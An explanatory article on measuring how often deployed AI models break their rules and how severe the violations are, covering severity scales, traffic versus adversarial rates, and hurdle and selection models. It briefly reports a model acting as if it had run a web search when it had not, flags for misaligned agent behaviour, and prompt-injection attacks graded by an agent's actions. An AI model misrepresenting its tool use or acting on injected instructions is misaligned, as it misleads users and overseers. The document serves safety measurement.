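# Reporting the Probability and Severity of Harmful Outputs from Deployed AI Models

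## What a violation rate and a severity level measure

Companies that release AI models set rules for what the models may not do, such as giving working instructions for a weapon or encouraging a user to self-harm. Models sometimes break these rules. Anyone who reports on these violations, whether the developer, a regulator or an outside researcher, has to describe how often they happen and how bad they are. Frequency alone can mislead, because a model that insults one user in 100,000 has the same violation rate as a model that gives one user in 100,000 a usable poison recipe.

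Law and technical standards include both probability and severity in their definitions of risk. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, has nearly the same definition, taken from an older guide for writers of safety standards. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is part of a framework now under revision and defines risk more loosely, as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. None of these definitions specifies how to combine the two parts (multiplying the rate by the average severity is one way). They also concern harm, while AI developers mostly count broken rules, even though a forbidden answer may be harmless and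 a permitted one may hurt someone.

Most AI safety results give only a rate. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) observe in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* that evaluations typically classify responses as harmful or safe and report the share in one category. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic summarises its tests on harmful requests this way, reporting high "harmless response rates". Some results single out the worse cases. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

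### Policy, violation and judge

A policy is the set of written rules that a model should follow, and a violation is a response that breaks one of them. A judge decides which responses are violations. The judge may be a person but is now usually another AI model following written grading instructions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed the grading instructions for each kind in advance so that counts from before and after a release would use the same rule.

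The judge's verdict can differ from the policy's true meaning. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the true standard as the ruling an expert would give on whether a response violates the policy. Researchers hardly ever have that ruling for every response, so they publish the share that the judge labelled as violations. Even a clear rule can produce a useless rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a response as bad if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this rule without error, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety.

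### The unit changes the rate

Live traffic means the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles, as opposed to prompts written or picked for a test. A sample of it seldom covers every kind of use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent, the Temporary Chat mode and any conversation with an attached file, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

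A rate also needs a denominator. The unit counted can be a response, a conversation, an agent run, or a user in a given week. A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, who hold 5,000 conversations and receive 50,000 responses in a week. The judge finds 20 violating responses, one of them high-severity, in 8 conversations held by 5 users.

| Unit | Number in the week | Number with a violation | Violation rate | High severity, among those with a violation |
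|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 1 in 20 |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 1 in 8 |
| User in the week | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1 in 5 |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, yet the rate per user is more than twelve times the rate per response. Severity also changes, because a conversation with several violations gets a single grade, here that of its worst response. If the same 20 violations had reached 20 different users, the rate per response would still be 0.04%, but the rate per user would be 2%. The gap between the rows therefore depends on how concentrated the violations are among conversations and users.

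OpenAI has published figures with this pattern, though they count what users wrote, not what the model did wrong. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania for about 0.07% of users active in a week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as unit, so the ratio between them reflects both differences. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

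### What severity can refer to

Severity may describe the content of a response, the action an agent took, or the harm that followed.

Content is the easiest to grade because the judge needs only the text. The grade applies to the response, not the request, because a user can ask for something terrible and get a mild answer. Hu and colleagues had annotators grade 1,250 prompts and the responses to them separately, and 61% of the responses were graded less severe than their prompts.

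An agent can send email or delete files, so its actions matter more than its text. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's run by its actions, on seven levels from L0 to L6. The grade depends on whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reached someone other than the user, and whether it gave another party new access or powers. The top level is for a chain of actions that get worse step by step. An agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file ranks low, while one that gives an outsider standing access to a confidential document reaches L5. A test that records only whether the attack succeeded would count both the same. At L1, the agent tried something harmful and a safeguard stopped it. Whether that counts as a violation depends on the policy.

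The legal definitions concern harm. The term "serious incident", used in the AI Act and the European Commission's text, covers a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Product safety officials grade harm similarly. The EU's four categories for dangerous products, as the UK regulator OPSS describes them, range from an injury that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death.

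Developers rarely observe harm of this kind. A log ends when the user closes the window, so it doesn't show what the user does with the answer, perhaps months later. Williams and colleagues' judges graded only the model's last response in each conversation. The researchers had already removed identifying details, which protects users but makes it hard to find out what happened to them. The injured person may never have used the system, a difficulty NIST raises for measuring AI impacts generally. Even when an injury is discovered, the model's answer is often one of several causes. Owiredu-Ashley's tests had no victims because the agents worked in a simulated office.

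A severity grade on a response is mostly a guess about consequences. Microsoft's *Harm categories* says the level is meant to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. A paragraph about poisons gets the same grade whether a novelist or someone planning a poisoning asked for it, even though the consequences could differ.

### A four-level scale, and why its average is a choice

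Microsoft's *Content Safety in the Azure AI Foundry portal* sets out a typical scale for content about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. In shortened form:

- Safe: the subject comes up, but in a general, journalistic, scientific or medical way.
- Low: prejudiced or stereotyped views, offensive language, fiction, and depictions at low intensity.
- Medium: insults or intimidation aimed at particular groups, depictions of people seeking and carrying out harmful instructions, and promotion of harm at medium intensity.
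- High: explicit and severe harmful instructions or abuse, and endorsement of extreme or illegal harm.

Hu and colleagues used these levels for their 1,250 responses. They found 95 at Low, 39 at Medium and 7 at High. If everything above Safe counts as a violation, the rate is 11.3%. Under a policy that tolerates Low content (which includes some fiction), it falls to 3.7%, and if only High content is forbidden, to 0.6%. So even a bare violation rate has a judgement about severity inside it, namely where the policy draws the line. (None of these percentages describes ordinary use. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level, and the researchers had switched content filtering off.)

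The scale is ordinal. High is worse than Medium and Medium is worse than Low, but the definitions don't specify by how much. The numbers attached to the levels are labels. Microsoft's text classifier can return grades from 0 to 7 or, in a trimmed version, 0, 2, 4 and 6, while Hu and colleagues number the same four levels 0 to 3. Averaging these grades requires assuming distances between them, and that assumption can affect which of two models looks worse.

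Suppose two models each produced 100 violations. Model A had 60 Low and 40 Medium, and Model B had 80 Low, 10 Medium and 10 High. If the levels are scored 1, 2 and 3, A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.3, so A looks worse. If High is scored 10 instead, B's average rises to 2.0 while A's stays at 1.4, so B looks worse. Both sets of scores keep the levels in the same order. Reporting the count at each level avoids having to choose scores, and it shows that A has more violations at Medium or above (40 against 20) while B has all the High ones.

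Owiredu-Ashley compares AI judges with a rule-based grader by the average number of levels between their grades. This measure implicitly treats the levels as evenly spaced, so mistaking a harmless run for a blocked attempt (L0 for L1) counts as much as mistaking a leak to an outsider for a grant of new powers (L4 for L5). Hu and colleagues take the worst grade across several categories, which involves a smaller assumption of the same kind, that Medium in hate speech is as severe as Medium in self-harm.

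### One prompt, live traffic and adversarial tests

Three different figures go by names like "failure rate", and they can differ by a factor of thousands for the same model.

A violation rate can describe a single prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then a violation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the chance that a response to one fixed prompt shows a given behaviour. The paper estimates it by sampling many responses or, for some behaviours, by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular text. Many prompts that seem safe after one try have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

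The traffic rate is the average of these chances over the prompts that users really send. If prompt x makes up a share w(x) of the traffic and has elicitation probability q(x), then the rate per response is

p = Σ w(x) q(x).

An adversarial success rate comes from prompts that testers wrote or selected to make the model fail. Testers often try each prompt several times and count a success if any try works. If each try works independently with probability q, the probability that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − q)^K.

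An invented example shows how far apart the three rates can be. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a determined attempt to get forbidden content, with a 10% chance of working, and every other prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation. The traffic rate is then about 10 violations per 100,000 responses, nearly all of them from the determined attempts. A test made up only of such attempts gives 10% with one try each and 65% with ten independent tries. To calculate the traffic rate from the 65%, a reader would need to know the number of tries and how common such prompts are in real use, and the test doesn't measure how common they are.

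Published adversarial rates also have this problem when compared with each other. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from drawing 392 responses per prompt and keeping the one most likely to count as a success, while the 31% came from a single response. At 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also took 160 prompts from another study, which had reported a 31% success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat with one try and no attack. When they asked each prompt 50 times, again without an attack but with the model's randomness turned up, the rate was 83%. Not all the prompts were harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten prompts about political activities called for an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

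OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these test cases because they were likely to draw a bad response, so the remaining 9% does not measure how often real conversations on the subject go wrong. For comparison, one of the more frequent faults that Williams and colleagues measured in live use occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. In these responses, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

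Adversarial tests remain useful for showing what a model can be made to do, and they can reveal failures that a traffic sample would miss. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably not contain.

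## How two-part and hurdle models separate rate from severity

When a judge grades a sample of live traffic, it records whether each response broke the policy and how severe the violation was in the few that did. Statisticians often analyse such data with a two-part model, which combines one model for whether an event happens with another for how large it is when it does. Insurers make the same division, according to *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), between claim frequency, which is how often covered losses occur, and severity, which is the money lost when one does. Prevention mainly makes losses rarer, while flexible operation and quick recovery may do more to make them smaller. For language models, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists failure probability, event rate and expected severity as separate things to assess.

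Suppose a judge who makes no mistakes reads 1,000,000 responses from a deployed model and finds 200 violations. Of these, 150 are low severity (scored 1), 40 are medium (scored 2) and 10 are high (scored 3).

### The mean and variance of severity

Let V equal 1 if a response is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the probability that V = 1. Let S be the severity of a violation, defined only when V = 1. The distribution of S, called the conditional severity, has mean μ and variance σ². Every response gets a score Y = VS, which is zero when there is no violation.

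A response scores zero with probability 1 − p and scores μ on average with probability p, so

E[Y] = (1 − p) × 0 + p × μ = pμ.

This average over all responses is the expected severity. In the example, p is 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02%, and μ is (150 × 1 + 40 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 200 = 1.30. Their product is 0.00026. Dividing the total score of 260 by the million responses gives the same answer. The formula holds even if violations are worse in the settings where they are more common, because μ is an average over the violations that occurred.

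For the variance, the mean of Y² is p(σ² + μ²). Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var[Y] = p(σ² + μ²) − p²μ² = pσ² + p(1 − p)μ².

The term pσ² comes from differences in severity among violations, and the other term comes from whether a violation occurs. Here σ² is 0.31, so the two terms are about 0.00006 and 0.00034, and most of the variance comes from whether a violation occurs. The standard deviation of Y is 0.02, about 77 times its mean, because nearly every response scores zero and a few score 1, 2 or 3.

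Very different records can have the same expected severity. A model with 260 low violations per million responses would also score 0.00026, and so, almost exactly, would one with 87 high violations and nothing else. The exceedance rate, which is the share of all responses with a violation at or above a given level, distinguishes them:

P(Y ≥ s) = p × P(S ≥ s, given a violation).

For high severity in the example, this is 0.02% × 5%, or 10 per million. Unlike μ, it doesn't depend on the scores chosen for the levels.

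### Why the two parts can be fitted separately

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a model, treated as a function of the model's unknown parameters. Analysts commonly fit a model by finding the parameter values that make the likelihood largest. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the probabilities that a violation is low, medium or high. If responses are independent, each clean response contributes a factor of 1 − p, and each violation of grade j contributes p × θⱼ. Multiplying the million factors together gives

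L = [p²⁰⁰ (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰⁰] × [θ₁¹⁵⁰ θ₂⁴⁰ θ₃¹⁰].

The left bracket contains only p and the right bracket contains only the θs, so each can be estimated without knowing the other. The best estimate of p is 200 in 1,000,000, and the best estimates of the θs are 75%, 20% and 5%. An analyst can therefore fit the occurrence part to all the responses and the severity part to the violations alone, using separate software if convenient.

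The 999,800 clean responses contain no information about how severe violations are. Although the sample has a million responses for estimating the rate, it has only 200 for estimating severity, and only 10 of those are high-severity.

The likelihood splits only if the two parts share no parameters and have no hidden link. It does not split if the model links each user's tendency towards frequent violations to their tendency towards severe ones. *Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data* (Farewell, Long and colleagues, 2017) explains this for patients with repeated measurements.

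### Adding predictors

A developer usually wants to know where violations happen as well as how many there are. Suppose 200,000 of the responses in the example come from long conversations and 800,000 from short ones, with 100 violations in each group.

| | Long conversations | Short conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Low, medium and high violations | 67, 26, 7 | 83, 14, 3 |
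| Violation rate | 0.05% | 0.0125% |
| Mean severity of a violation (μ) | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Expected severity | 0.00070 | 0.00015 |

The usual choice for the occurrence part is logistic regression. It works with the odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α₀ + α₁x.

Here x is 1 for a long conversation and 0 for a short one. The odds are four times as high in long conversations, so α₁ is log 4, or about 1.39. Other predictors, such as the topic or the user's country, add terms to the right-hand side.

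For graded severity, a common choice is the ordered logit, also known as the cumulative logit. It applies the same idea to each cut in the scale:

log[P(S > j) / P(S ≤ j)] = βx − τⱼ, for j = 1 and 2.

Each cut has its own threshold τⱼ, but both have the same β, which is called the proportional-odds assumption. In the table, the odds that a violation is medium or high are 33 to 67 in long conversations and 17 to 83 in short ones, a ratio of about 2.4. The odds that it is high are 7 to 93 and 3 to 97, again a ratio of about 2.4, so a single β of about 0.88 describes both cuts. The fit uses only the order of the grades, and the scores 1, 2 and 3 are needed only to calculate μ.

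*Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (2026) combines a logistic model of whether a tooth has any decay with a proportional-odds model of how severe the decay is among affected teeth. The two models may have different predictors.

The proportional-odds assumption can fail. Suppose instead that the long conversations had 28 medium and 5 high violations and the short ones had 12 and 5. The ratio would still be 2.4 at the lower cut but would be 1 at the upper cut. A single β would then imply that a violation in a long conversation is more likely to be high than one in a short conversation, which the counts contradict. *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (Selman, 2025) cites a review of COVID trials that found such discrepancies between the overall odds ratio and the ratio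 at the clinically important cut. Analysts can instead fit a separate logistic regression at each cut or let β vary between some cuts.

Both remedies need enough cases in the top grade. *Large Language Models for Injury Surveillance* (2025) examined e-bike injuries using two data sources. One had seven severity levels, several with few cases, so the researchers merged the seven levels into three to keep the estimates stable. A safety report that merged "high" into "medium" would also make its estimates more stable, but it would lose the separate count of "high" cases, which readers probably care about most.

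### Severity as an amount

When severity is a quantity, such as the money an agent lost or the number of files it deleted, ordered grades are unnecessary, and the severity part can be a gamma regression or a log-normal model. Both restrict severity to positive values and allow a long right tail. The gamma regression usually models the mean μ as log μ = β₀ + β₁x, so each one-unit increase in x multiplies the mean by a fixed factor.

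In the log-normal version, the logarithm of severity follows an ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors of variance s². In the original units, mean severity is exp(β₀ + β₁x + s²/2), and leaving out the s²/2 gives the median instead. If s is 2, the mean is more than seven times the median. Duan, Manning and Morris (1983) compared models of medical spending by fitting them to one part of the data and predicting the rest. One model came closer to satisfying its distributional assumptions and converted back to the original units with a correction estimated from the data, without assuming normal errors. It gave better forecasts than simpler models.

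Analysts also have to use the data to choose a distribution. Wooldridge (2017), in *Two-Part Models and Selection Models for Corner Solution Outcomes*, fitted a log-normal model and a truncated normal one (a bell curve with everything at or below zero removed) to two standard datasets. The log-normal fitted far better for gifts to charity, but the truncated normal did for hours of paid work.

The choice matters most when a few cases dominate the total. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) applies a formula from seismology, log₁₀ N = a − bm, to errors by 21 open-weight language models, where N is the number of errors of severity m or worse. When b is small, the count falls slowly as severity rises, and the rare errors can be catastrophic. With severity scores based on human consensus, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but values of b whose 95% confidence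 intervals did not overlap. With AI judges' scores alone, the number was 31. The study covered errors of accuracy, not policy violations, but for both, a distribution that fits the many small cases well can badly underestimate the worst ones.

### How a predictor changes expected severity

A predictor can affect expected severity through the rate, through conditional severity, or through both. For a small change in x,

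dE[Y]/dx = μ × dp/dx + p × dμ/dx.

Long conversations have 4 times the violation rate of short ones and 1.17 times the mean severity, so their expected severity is 4 × 1.17 ≈ 4.67 times as high. With a logistic occurrence part and a severity part that models log μ, the effect of x on the logarithm of expected severity is α₁(1 − p) + β₁, which is close to α₁ + β₁ when violations are rare.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the developer installs a filter that stops 120 of the 150 low violations and none of the others, leaving 30 low, 40 medium and 10 high. The rate falls by 60%, to 80 per million, while the mean severity of a violation rises from 1.30 to 1.75. Expected severity falls by 46%, to 0.00014. Someone who looked only at μ might conclude that the filter had made the model more dangerous, although no response got worse.

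The average rose because the set of violations changed. Farewell and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of arthritis patients. The group of patients with any disability changed from one visit to the next, so the average over all patients was easier to justify as a clinical target than the average among those with disability.

An analyst mainly interested in the overall average can use a marginalized two-part model, which *Diet, Nutrition, Obesity, and Their Implications for COVID-19 Mortality* developed for data on deaths. It keeps the occurrence part but replaces the equation for μ with one for E[Y], so each predictor has a single coefficient for its effect on the overall average. For the filter, that coefficient would be log(0.14/0.26), or about −0.62. However, the model has no separate coefficient for a predictor's effect on conditional severity.

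### Counting violations in a conversation

The same approach works when the unit is a conversation and the outcome is the number of violations in it. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) credits the hurdle model for counts to Mullahy (1986). A binary model covers whether the count gets past zero, which is the hurdle, and a zero-truncated distribution covers the positive counts. Truncating means removing the probability of zero and scaling up the rest to total 1. With a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, the hurdle model is

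P(N = 0) = 1 − h

P(N = k) = h × [λᵏe^(−λ) / k!] / [1 − e^(−λ)], for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here h is the violation rate per conversation, and λ determines how many violations a conversation has if it has any. The likelihood splits as before. Economists often call a model "two-part" when its positive values are amounts and "hurdle" when they are counts. Both names fit the model of graded violations above because all its zeros come from the occurrence part.

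Suppose the million responses belong to 100,000 conversations, and the 200 violations fall in 120 of them: 80 conversations have one violation, 20 have two, 10 have three and 10 have five. An ordinary Poisson model with the correct average of 0.002 violations per conversation would predict almost 200 conversations with exactly one violation and less than one with several, but 40 have several. The hurdle model exactly matches the number of conversations with violations and estimates λ at about 1.13, but it predicts only about one conversation with five or more violations, against the 10 observed. A truncated negative binomial, which allows more spread than a Poisson, would be a better choice for the positive counts.

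*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) used this version to study how many relevant web pages language models read but failed to cite. Most answers had no such gap, and the counts for the rest were skewed. The paper fitted a logistic model for whether there was any gap and a zero-truncated negative binomial for its size. The predictors included model family, topic, answer length and number of search results. The effect of model family could vary by topic in the part for size but not in the part for occurrence.

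### What a zero means in other models

Several other models also fit data with many zeros. The main difference between them is what a zero represents.

| Model | Meaning of a zero | Applied to violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | The event did not happen | The response or conversation had no violation |
| Zero-inflated | The event was impossible, or it was possible and did not happen | Nobody asked for anything risky, or somebody did and the model behaved |
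| Tobit | An underlying quantity was zero or below | The response's hidden "badness" stayed under the line |
| Selection | The amount is missing | A severity exists, or would have existed, but nobody observed it |

A zero-inflated model fits the conversation counts as well as the hurdle model does, but its interpretation differs. With λ again at 1.13, it implies that about 178 of the 100,000 conversations were at risk, of which 120 had violations and about 58 had none by chance. The figure of 58 is inferred from the assumption that the counts are Poisson, which there is already reason to doubt from the data. A developer who wants to know how many conversations are at risk would do better to have a judge label the users' requests.

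*A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* (Feng, 2021) tested both models on simulated datasets of 300 to 700 observations. When the data came from a hurdle model, the two fitted equally well unless some group had fewer zeros than the count distribution predicted. The zero-inflated model then fitted worse, because it can only add zeros. Live traffic could include such a group if a few accounts belonged to professional testers who got a violation in nearly every conversation. When the data came from a zero-inflated model, the hurdle model usually fitted about as well, but it fitted worse when the two kinds of zero arose in clearly different ways. The zero-inflated model is not useful for modeling the severity of a single violation, because a violation always has a grade of at least 1.

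The Tobit model is older than both. Amemiya's survey *Tobit Models* recounts that Tobin built it in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods, an amount that cannot be negative. The model has one underlying quantity that follows a normal distribution. The analyst sees its value when it is positive and a zero otherwise. *A probit- log- skew-normal mixture model for repeated measures data* points out that one process and one set of coefficients therefore determine both whether the response is positive and how large it is.

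Wooldridge shows that in a Tobit model a predictor must change the probability and the size in the same direction. If one predictor has twice another's effect on the probability, it must also have twice the effect on the size. A Tobit model therefore cannot represent the filter that lowered the rate of violations and raised their mean severity. It fits poorly even for the difference between long and short conversations, where rate and severity both rise. If the rate rises from 0.0125% to 0.05%, a Tobit model with constant variance implies that mean severity rises by about 9%, but in the table it rises by 17%.

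*Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables* (Cragg, 1971) removed the restriction by using one equation for whether a household buys and another for how much it spends. Cragg also studied durable goods, and noted that most consumers probably buy none of a given kind in a given period, while those who do buy can spend widely varying amounts. The Tobit model is a special case of the truncated normal version, in which the two sets of coefficients are proportional, so an analyst can test whether the simpler model is enough.

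Wooldridge's charity data show how much the extra freedom of a hurdle model can matter. Of 4,268 people, 1,707 gave money. People who received more letters each year were more likely to give, but the number of letters had no clear effect on how much givers gave. The truncated normal hurdle model fitted much better than the Tobit, and the log-normal one fitted better still. One more letter a year raised the average gift by an estimated 0.60 guilders in the Tobit model and 0.88 in the log-normal hurdle model.

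Another single-model option is the Tweedie distribution, which combines a lump of probability at zero with a continuous spread of positive values. In simulations of medical costs, *Tweedie distributions for fitting semicontinuous health care utilization cost data* found that Tweedie models could beat two-part models when fewer than 20% of the values were zero. Above that share, two-part models began to do better. In the example here, 99.98% of responses score zero.

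### The dispute in health economics

Two-part models became standard in health economics through work on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American trial that gave families different insurance plans and recorded their medical spending. Many people spent nothing in a year, so Duan and colleagues modelled whether a person used any care separately from how much the users spent.

Other economists preferred selection models like those James Heckman developed in the 1970s. A selection model has one equation for whether the amount is observed and another for the amount itself, and it allows the unobserved causes in the two equations to be correlated. Wages are the classic example. People without jobs have no recorded wage, but they would earn something if they worked, and people who choose to work may differ from those who don't in ways the data don't record. The model uses the correlation,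 usually written ρ, to estimate what everyone would earn.

Hay and Olsen argued that the two-part model was only a special case of the selection model, which would make the selection model the safer choice because it would cover more possibilities. Duan, Manning and Morris (1984) replied that the proof relied on an unstated assumption that could not hold. They gave a counterexample, a two-part model in which the tendency to use care and the amount spent were positively related. They also argued that the two-part model describes what people actually spent, while the selection model describes what they would potentially spend. On the RAND data, the two-part estimates did as well as the selection model's or better.

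Much of the later argument was about whether analysts can estimate ρ from data at all. A selection model adds a correction term to the amount equation, calculated from the occurrence equation. If both equations have the same predictors, the correction term is nearly a straight-line function of them, and the analyst can't easily separate its effect from theirs. The remedy is an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether the amount is observed but not the amount itself. Leung and Yu (1996) traced the selection model's poor results in some earlier simulations to this collinearity, and found that the model could do well when collinearity was low. Dow and Norton (2003) recommended deciding first whether a zero is a real outcome or stands for a missing one.

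Wooldridge gives examples of the overlap. In a selection model of working hours with no exclusion restriction, the estimate of ρ was −0.97, which he calls implausible. In the charity data, the selection model fitted slightly better than the log-normal hurdle model, but in the equation for gift size, the coefficient on how often a person had responded to past letters went from slightly positive to clearly negative. The log-normal versions of the two models give the overall average E[Y] the same form apart from a constant, so the average alone can't show which model is right.

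*Sample selection versus two-part models revisited* compared the two approaches using data on women's smoking and drinking. It generally favoured the two-part model but advised judging each case separately.

### When a violation's severity is missing

For most reports on violations, Dow and Norton's question has a clear answer, because a response that followed the policy has no hidden severity. Wooldridge says of such outcomes that "a zero is a zero", and notes that it makes no sense to ask how much a family would give to charity if it gave nothing. The hurdle model is therefore the natural starting point for these reports.

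A missing value is different from a zero. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models with word associations that required a choice between A and B. It modelled separately whether a model gave a valid answer. When a model gave neither letter, there was no choice to analyse, and recording a zero would have meant making up a result.

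Severity scores can be missing in a similar way when people grade only some of the violations. Suppose an automatic filter flags half of the 200 violations for human review and tends to catch the worse ones, so reviewers see 60 low, 30 medium and all 10 high. The mean severity is 1.50 for the violations they grade, 1.10 for the 100 they never see, and 1.30 for all 200. If the developer enters the unseen violations as zeros, the reported rate is half the true rate and expected severity falls from 0.00026 to 0.00015. Fitting a hurdle model to these records would reproduce the mistake, because 100 of the zeros are actually violations.

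A selection model may be appropriate here, and also for counterfactual questions, such as how severe the responses blocked by a safety filter would have been if users had received them. It needs a credible exclusion restriction, which the developer can often create by having reviewers also read a random sample of the unflagged responses. The random draw determines which unflagged responses they read but has no effect on severity. If the sample is large enough, the developer can directly estimate what the filter missed, without estimating ρ.

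## When rate and severity depend on each other

The formula pμ for expected severity holds by definition, whether or not the rate of violations and their severity are related. The same is true within a single context x, such as a topic, a language or a type of user:

E[Y | x] = p(x)μ(x).

Here p(x) is the violation rate in that context and μ(x) is the mean severity of its violations.

Independence is hard to define for a single response, because a response that followed the policy has no severity to compare with that of a violation. Dependence appears when analysts compare groups of responses across topics, users, or model versions, or compare traffic with and without a filter. Analysts then make mistakes if they multiply a rate by a mean severity that was averaged differently, or reuse a mean severity after conditions have changed.

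### Traffic that mixes safe and risky uses

Suppose 90% of a model's traffic consists of everyday requests (segment A), with a violation rate of 0.01% and a mean severity of 1.2. The other 10% consists of riskier requests (segment B), with a rate of 0.5% and a mean severity of 2.0. A million responses then look like this:

| | Segment A | Segment B | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
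| Violations | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Mean severity of a violation | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.88 |
| Total severity | 108 | 1,000 | 1,108 |

The true expected severity is 0.00111. An analyst who weights the two mean severities by traffic gets 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.28. Multiplying that by the overall rate of 0.059% gives 0.00076, which is about a third too low. The weights are wrong because segment B has a tenth of the responses but 85% of the violations.

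If w(x) is the share of traffic in context x, the general rule is

Σ w(x)p(x)μ(x) = [Σ w(x)p(x)] × [Σ w(x)μ(x)] + Cov(p, μ),

where the covariance measures how far rate and severity rise and fall together across the traffic. Here it is 0.00035, which is exactly the amount missing from the analyst's figure. If the riskier segment had milder violations, the covariance would be negative and the shortcut would give too high a figure.

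This mistake is easy to make when people grade severity separately from counting violations. To save time, reviewers might grade 50 violations from each segment. That gives usable estimates of 1.2 and 2.0, but they still have to weight each estimate by the segment's share of violations, which they can only get from the traffic counts. Pooling the 100 graded violations would give a mean of about 1.6, which is also wrong.

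Even a correctly weighted mean applies only to the mix of traffic that produced it. If segment B shrinks to 1% of traffic and the model behaves as before within each segment, the overall rate falls to 0.0149% and the mean severity of a violation falls from 1.88 to 1.47. A report that combined the new rate with last year's mean severity would overstate expected severity by 28%.

An analyst can test for this kind of dependence by checking whether violations in different segments have the same distribution of grades. In the earlier example, the long conversations had 67 low, 26 medium and 7 high violations, and the short ones had 83, 14 and 3. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a statistic of 6.9 with two degrees of freedom. If the two groups had the same severity distribution, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The test assumes that violations are independent,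 so it overstates the evidence if a few users account for many of them. The analyst should also choose the segments in advance, because trying enough ways of dividing the traffic will produce a difference by chance.

### Repeat violations by one user or agent

One user may receive several violating responses in a week, and one agent may break the rules several times in a run. The total severity per user then depends on the number of violations and on whether users with many violations also get worse ones.

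Let N be a user's number of violations, and let m(n) be the mean severity of a violation among users who have n of them. Users with no violations have no m(n), so it is simplest to begin with those who have at least one. A user with n violations has an expected total of n × m(n), and averaging over these users gives

E[total] = E[N × m(N)].

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Rearranging that definition gives

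E[total] = E[N] × E[m(N)] + Cov(N, m(N)).

Multiplying the result by the share of users with at least one violation extends it to all users. Shi and Zhao (2019), in *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims*, write the expected loss on an insurance policy in the same way, as the mean of a product: the claim count times the mean claim size given that count.

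The formula works equally well for conversations. The earlier example had 200 violations in 120 conversations, with a total severity of 260. Suppose the conversations with more violations also had worse ones:

| Violations in the conversation | Conversations | Mean severity, m(n) | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.10 | 88 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.20 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.40 | 42 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.64 | 82 |

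The 120 conversations average 1.67 violations each, and the average of m(N) over the conversations is 1.19. The product of these averages is 1.98 per conversation, or 237 in all, which is about 9% below the true total. The difference is the covariance, 0.19 per conversation.

Multiplying the 200 violations by their pooled mean severity of 1.30 gives a total of 260 with no correction, because the pooled mean already gives more weight to conversations with many violations. It equals the average over conversations plus the covariance divided by the mean count: 1.19 + 0.19/1.67 = 1.30. *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (2026) addresses the same gap in insurance, where pooled claims over-represent policyholders who claim often, and derives a correction to recover the underlying distribution of claim sizes. The pooled mean is right for calculating total severity, but the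 average over conversations better describes a typical conversation that went wrong.

The covariance can also be negative. A user who spends an evening getting a model to tell rude jokes may collect dozens of low-severity violations, while another user's only violation may come from a serious question about poisons.

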